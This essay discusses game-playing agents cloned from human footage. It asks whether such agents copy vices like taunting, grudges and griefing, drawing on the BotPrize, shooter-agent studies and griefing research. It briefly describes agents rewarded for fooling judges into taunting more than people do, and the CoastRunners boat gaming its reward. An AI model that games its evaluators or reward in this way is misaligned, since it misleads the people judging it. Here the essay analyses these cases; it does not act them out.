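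An agent might be trained on players who taunt a beaten opponent, by crouching over the body, after 10% of their wins. If it copies them well, it taunts at the same rate, so it is statistically close to the recordings. Observers will probably take it for human, because taunting serves no purpose for a program written only to win. But an opponent who came for a friendly match may feel mocked, and a decent player would not have taunted. A Tekken 8 ghost trained on such a player might behave this way.

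The taunt could even help the agent to fool people. Suppose half the clips that a judge sees show people and half show bots, and that a taunt appears in 10% of the human clips but only 1% of the bot clips. After a taunt, the probability that the player is human is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91, or 91%.

An agent that taunted in every clip would seem more human to judges each time, even though it would be taunting ten times as often as people do. Rewarding an agent for convincing judges could therefore make it more spiteful than the players in its training footage. A judge who watched a whole evening of play would notice the excess, and judges would stop treating taunts as a sign of a human player once many bots taunted.

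| Agent | Close to recorded play? | Taken for human? | Acts decently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunts after 10% of wins, as the players did | Yes | Probably | No |
| Taunts after every win | No | Probably, in a short clip | No |
| Never taunts, and aims in sudden jerks | No | Probably not | Yes |

Some players don't mind being taunted, contrary to the assumption behind the last column, and many games include taunts as ordinary commands. A developer who wants an agent to behave decently therefore has to specify which players' standards it should meet.

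*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly asks which humans an agent should imitate and whether all human behaviors are equally valid targets. It proposes a negative definition of humanlike play, starting by ruling out behavior that looks clearly unnatural. One experiment penalized the agent for repeating itself in loops. This approach would remove the jerky aim in the table but not the taunt, which looks natural. A developer could also exclude griefing, but on the grounds that it is wrong rather than unnatural, since people do it.

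### Grudges in the BotPrize

The best-known test of whether people take game bots for human was the BotPrize, a competition that began in 2008. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, the competition's founder, Hingston (2009), adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In Hingston's version, the judge plays a video game with a person and a bot and must tell them apart by their play alone. Hingston said the contest tested only whether bots seemed human. He also thought a good bot should imitate any quirk of human psychology that affects the judges' perception, and the same reasoning would include a vice if judges associated it with people.

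The first contest used Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooter, with five judges, five bots and five human players. Each judge played ten-minute matches in which everyone fought everyone else. The human players were computer science students who were told to play normally and could win $150. Hingston disabled chat because it would have made the bots easy to identify. Players had few ways to misbehave, since there were no teammates to sabotage or buildings to wreck. To pass, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human, and none did.

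Later contests gave every player a special gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. In 2012, two bots, UT^2 and MirrorBot, passed the 50% mark needed for the grand prize. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012), both had a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%.

These percentages rest on few judgements. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by UT^2's developers Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports 27 judgements of UT^2 and 23 of MirrorBot, so the winning scores correspond to 14 and 12 verdicts of "human". If the 27 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for UT^2 would run from about 34% to 69%, which includes the human average. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News that the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had won a warm-up competition the month before. The scores show that people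 can fail such a test, but they still do not establish that the bots were more convincing than people.

Jacob Schrum, another of UT^2's makers, told UT Austin News that people tend to pursue particular opponents even when it isn't in their interest, and that "when humans have a grudge, they'll chase after an enemy". The bot imitated this trait. It had a list of eleven behaviours in order of priority and used the first one that the situation called for. Chasing came eighth, after collecting weapons, judging and fighting.

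UT^2's fighting came from an evolutionary search that favoured networks that dealt damage, avoided damage and kept off the walls. Schrum and colleagues used recordings of people only to help the bot find its way around, and they excluded recordings made in the presence of opponents, so the bot did not learn its grudges from them. Its makers seem to have added the chasing deliberately. UT^2 is therefore evidence that they considered grudges humanlike, but not that agents pick them up from footage. Its score applies to the whole bot, so it doesn't show whether the judges agreed. Testing that would have required entering a second UT^2 with the chasing switched off.

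Repeatedly following and attacking one player would be harassment on a building server. A developer who copied this behavior into a companion agent because it looked human in a shooter would be adding misconduct.

In slides from before the win, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen (2012) raised doubts about the test itself. They noted that the game's built-in bots had been the most humanlike bots and that "humans are not very human either", and they wondered whether judging changed the game. In other slides, they described judges who set traps, such as trying to get an opponent to follow them, and asked whether being humanlike should mean acting like a judge. People who stop fighting to study each other may be a poor guide to how people normally play.

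*MirrorBot* describes the other winner, a bot that mirrors the behavior of other players, and argues that this made it seem more human. The same program might therefore appear friendly if it met a player who jumped around in greeting, and spiteful if it met one who crouched over bodies.

### What observers of shooter agents notice

An earlier experiment by Laird and Duchi, summarised by Hingston, came closer to testing aggression. They varied the settings of bots in the shooter Quake and showed recordings of bots and people to eight judges. A bot's decision time and aiming skill affected how human it seemed, but its aggressiveness did not. The judges correctly identified people in 16 of 18 cases and bots in 27 of 48. The results varied so much that Hingston calls them only indicative, so they don't rule out a modest effect of aggression. Quake is also meant to be played aggressively, so the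 experiment did not test vice.

There is better evidence that people see errors as humanlike than that they see aggression that way, and an agent can make humanlike errors without having any human vices. Hingston gives superhuman skill as an example of what makes a bot frustrating and unconvincing. UT^2's developers made the bot's shots less accurate at long range and during fast movement, because its evolutionary training would otherwise have produced perfect aim.

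*Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors* (Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant recent study of cloned shooter agents. The researchers recorded 48.6 hours of play by 28 people in a game modelled on VALORANT, in which one team of two tries to plant a bomb and the other tries to stop it. They cloned the players with networks of six sizes and measured how closely the agents matched the players statistically and whether observers took an agent for human.

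For statistical closeness, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where *P* and *Q* are the human and agent distributions of some quantity, such as kills per round, and *M* is their average. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. The network that they judged best overall scored 0.002 for kills when attacking but 0.545 for average speed. Most of the agents moved faster than people do. An agent can therefore be close to human play in one respect and far from it in another, and none of the quantities measured here was misconduct. A player who wasted abilities to spite a teammate could use as many per round as one who used them well.

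Next, 20 experienced gamers each watched 32 clips lasting 15 seconds, half of people and half of agents, and could replay them.

| Clips showing | Called human | Called a bot | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Cloned agents | 30% | 54% | 16% |

Justesen and colleagues emphasise that nearly a third of the verdicts on the agents were wrong. However, viewers called people human twice as often as they called the agents human, so they could often tell the difference. The paper reports only these verdicts, not the cues viewers relied on, so it cannot show whether aggression, spite or mistakes made an agent seem more human. It cites other work that collected judges' reasons in their own words, but that work was about how characters navigate.

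Fifteen seconds is also too short to recognise most spite. A viewer might see one player shoot another but would not know that the same player had ignored everyone else for the past five minutes. The footage probably contained little misconduct, because the players came to organised events and had instructions on how to approach the match, such as catching the other team off guard.

Observers can find other agents more humanlike than one that directly copies human play. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), judges compared pairs of videos and chose the more humanlike one. Videos of people won 74% of their comparisons. The best agent, which combined reinforcement learning with the paper's method for keeping actions close to human ones, won 71%, compared with 43% for plain behaviour cloning and 14% for a conventional reinforcement-learning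 agent. None of these agents played a shooter, and their task gave them no opportunity to be spiteful.

The closest 2026 studies also concern other activities. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) used 22 evaluators. When agents had to turn an object in a simulated hand, the evaluators often found no reliable cue, and the strongest agents passed for human almost as often as chance would predict. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a chess test in which people explain how they identified the AI. Two annotators sort the reasons into tactics, position, style and no identifiable cue. The scheme has no category for bad manners, which is understandable because the study shows people segments of chess games.

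None of these studies asked judges whether misconduct made a player seem more human. The BASALT Minecraft competition came closest, because its judges rated both harm to villages and human-likeness. Nobody appears to have published whether the two ratings were correlated, but researchers could check using the released answers. They would again have to control for skill, which probably also makes an agent seem more human.

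A direct experiment would use pairs of clips that differ only in whether the player taunts, chases or sabotages somebody. Some viewers would say whether they thought the player was human, and others would say whether they would want to play with them. The study would need about 380 independent judgements of each kind of clip to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of "human" judgements. Justesen's viewers made 320 judgements of each kind, but these were not independent because the same 20 people watched the same clips.

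### Why people grief

A video can show a player behaving like a griefer, but not the player's motives. *A taxonomy of griefer type by motivation* (Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew, 2017) defines griefing partly by its motive, which is personal pleasure and possibly gain. Richard Bartle's 1996 account of players in text-based online worlds likewise describes "killers", who enjoy imposing themselves on others and value the distress they cause.

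These motives affect how a person griefs. Someone who enjoys a victim's anger is likely to look for people who react and lose interest in those who don't. A cloned agent can copy some of this if the reaction is visible on screen. But if the victim protests over voice chat and the policy takes in only pictures, the griefer in the recordings continues or stops for no apparent reason. The copy may then carry on when the original player would have become bored.

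People also disagree about which acts are griefing. In *Participant observation of griefing in a journey through the World of Warcraft*, Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew treat the term as subjective and document what it might cover, based on several years of observing play. Players who call themselves griefers are more likely than others to regard the disputed acts as part of the game, which people must learn to accept. A developer who hired only these players to label footage would probably get a more permissive standard of decent play.

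In *Homo Ludens* (1938), the historian Johan Huizinga described play as taking place within a "magic circle", which has its own rules apart from those of ordinary life. He distinguished the cheat, who pretends to accept the rules, from the spoilsport, who rejects them and so destroys the shared pretence. An aimbot user resembles the cheat, because the unfair advantage is useful only while everybody else keeps playing. A griefer who floods a town with lava is closer to the spoilsport.

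On this view, ruthless play can be decent if it is part of the game. The media scholar Mia Consalvo objected in *There Is No Magic Circle* (2009) that players bring outside concerns and relationships into games, and that the rules never fully exclude them. Her objection applies well to griefing, because a player who loses a house that took a week to build has lost a week's work even if the server's rules allow it. Rules also differ between games. Jiang and colleagues found that codes of conduct for large online role-playing games, whose players belong to lasting communities, contained more rules specific to their setting.

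A single standard of decency for agents would be wrong in many games. It would forbid bluffing in a game about deception, or permit raids on a server where neighbours had agreed not to fight. A developer could instead start with the local rules and ask players there about cases the rules don't cover.

### Which uses need vice

Testing moderation is the clearest reason to keep misconduct in an agent, although nobody appears to have published this argument for agents cloned from footage. Suppose a studio runs 100 griefing agents on a closed server and its detection software flags 70. The studio then knows the software missed 30. Player reports couldn't provide that number, because victims don't report everything. The agents need to be statistically close to real griefers for this test to work. Exaggerated griefers might convince an observer, but they would be easier to detect and so make the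 software look better than it is.

Players could also practise against agents that behave badly. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News that the BotPrize methods should help to make virtual training environments more realistic, but he did not argue for including misconduct. Hingston reports an experiment in which players found bots trained on human play more fun and more humanlike than scripted ones, but it doesn't show that spite was part of the fun. None of these researchers has clearly argued in print for training people against cheats or griefers, though the idea seems reasonable when players know what they are agreeing to.

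Cases are harder when an agent represents a particular person. Justesen and colleagues suggest that bots could stand in for players who drop out of a match, or imitate someone's style so that others can play against it. If the missing player often abandons teammates, a faithful substitute would do so too, though the teammates who asked for a replacement probably didn't want that habit. Spick and colleagues similarly want cloned agents to provide realistic opponents or allies, but the same realistic behavior can make an agent a better opponent and a much worse ally.

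Teammates and assistants are meant to help the people they play with, so the argument for removing misconduct from them is simple. Jelley and colleagues, who trained the Bleeding Edge agent, treat play learned from malicious players as undesirable and propose correcting it after cloning. Forza's Dan Greenawalt took a similar position on opponents when he presented the option to limit Drivatars' aggression. Both positions assume that an agent can be humanlike without being unpleasant.

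Agents that misbehave might also change what people consider normal. Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated exposure to abuse in games desensitises players and reinforces aggressive behaviour, even outside the game. That research concerns abuse between people, so it may not apply to players who know their opponent is a bot. If it does, filling empty matches with agents that grief as often as people do would keep exposing players to abuse even if human players behaved better.

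A studio could serve both uses with one model by training it with conduct labels, then asking for "bad" play on the test server and "good" play everywhere else. But anyone who obtained the model could ask for "bad" play in a public game. Training separate models would cost more but would keep the griefing policy out of the released product.

### Are familiar vices easier to police?

One argument for tolerating copied misconduct is that people already know how to deal with it. Moderators recognise a player who sabotages the team, codes of conduct forbid it, and software trained on human offenders may detect an agent that behaves like them. An agent trained only for reward may find a behaviour that no rule forbids, as the CoastRunners boat did when it circled in a lagoon. Neither this argument nor the main reply to it appears to have been published in work on game agents.

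An agent can play like a person without having a person's restraint, shame or response to punishment. A person who has ruined a stranger's game may stop after someone demands an apology, or because a friend is watching. A cloned policy copies only the restraint that is predictable from its observations.

Punishment makes the difference easiest to see. Suppose griefers attack at 40% of opportunities on servers without bans and at 5% on servers with them, and that the footage contains equal numbers of opportunities from both. If nothing on the screen shows which servers ban people, the best copy of these griefers attacks at

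½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%

of opportunities on every server. When a server introduces bans, the rate among its human griefers falls from 40% to 5%, but the agent's rate stays the same. Moderators who judged the new policy by its effect on people would expect too much of it.

Banning an account may also achieve less against an agent than against a person. A banned person can return under another name, but many copies of one agent can play at once, and removing one does not deter the others. However, the developer can correct every copy with a single update, so agents are easier to police than human griefers if the developer cooperates and knows how to fix the fault.

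Misconduct copied from people may not stay humanlike. For instance, a clumsy agent that hits a villager by accident may keep attacking, whereas most people would stop. Each blow looks like something a person might do, but the reason for it is peculiar to the agent. Moderators who treated the attack as ordinary malice would look for a motive and might miss the accident that started it.

The argument for familiar vices is strongest for detection, because software can recognise a known pattern whatever caused it. It is weaker for deterrence. A developer could measure how much weaker by running the agent on a test server with and without a penalty for griefing, such as expulsion for the rest of the match, and counting its attacks per opportunity while it is in the game. A policy with fixed weights and no memory of earlier matches should attack just as often after its tenth expulsion as before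 its first, unless a warning about the penalty appears on screen.
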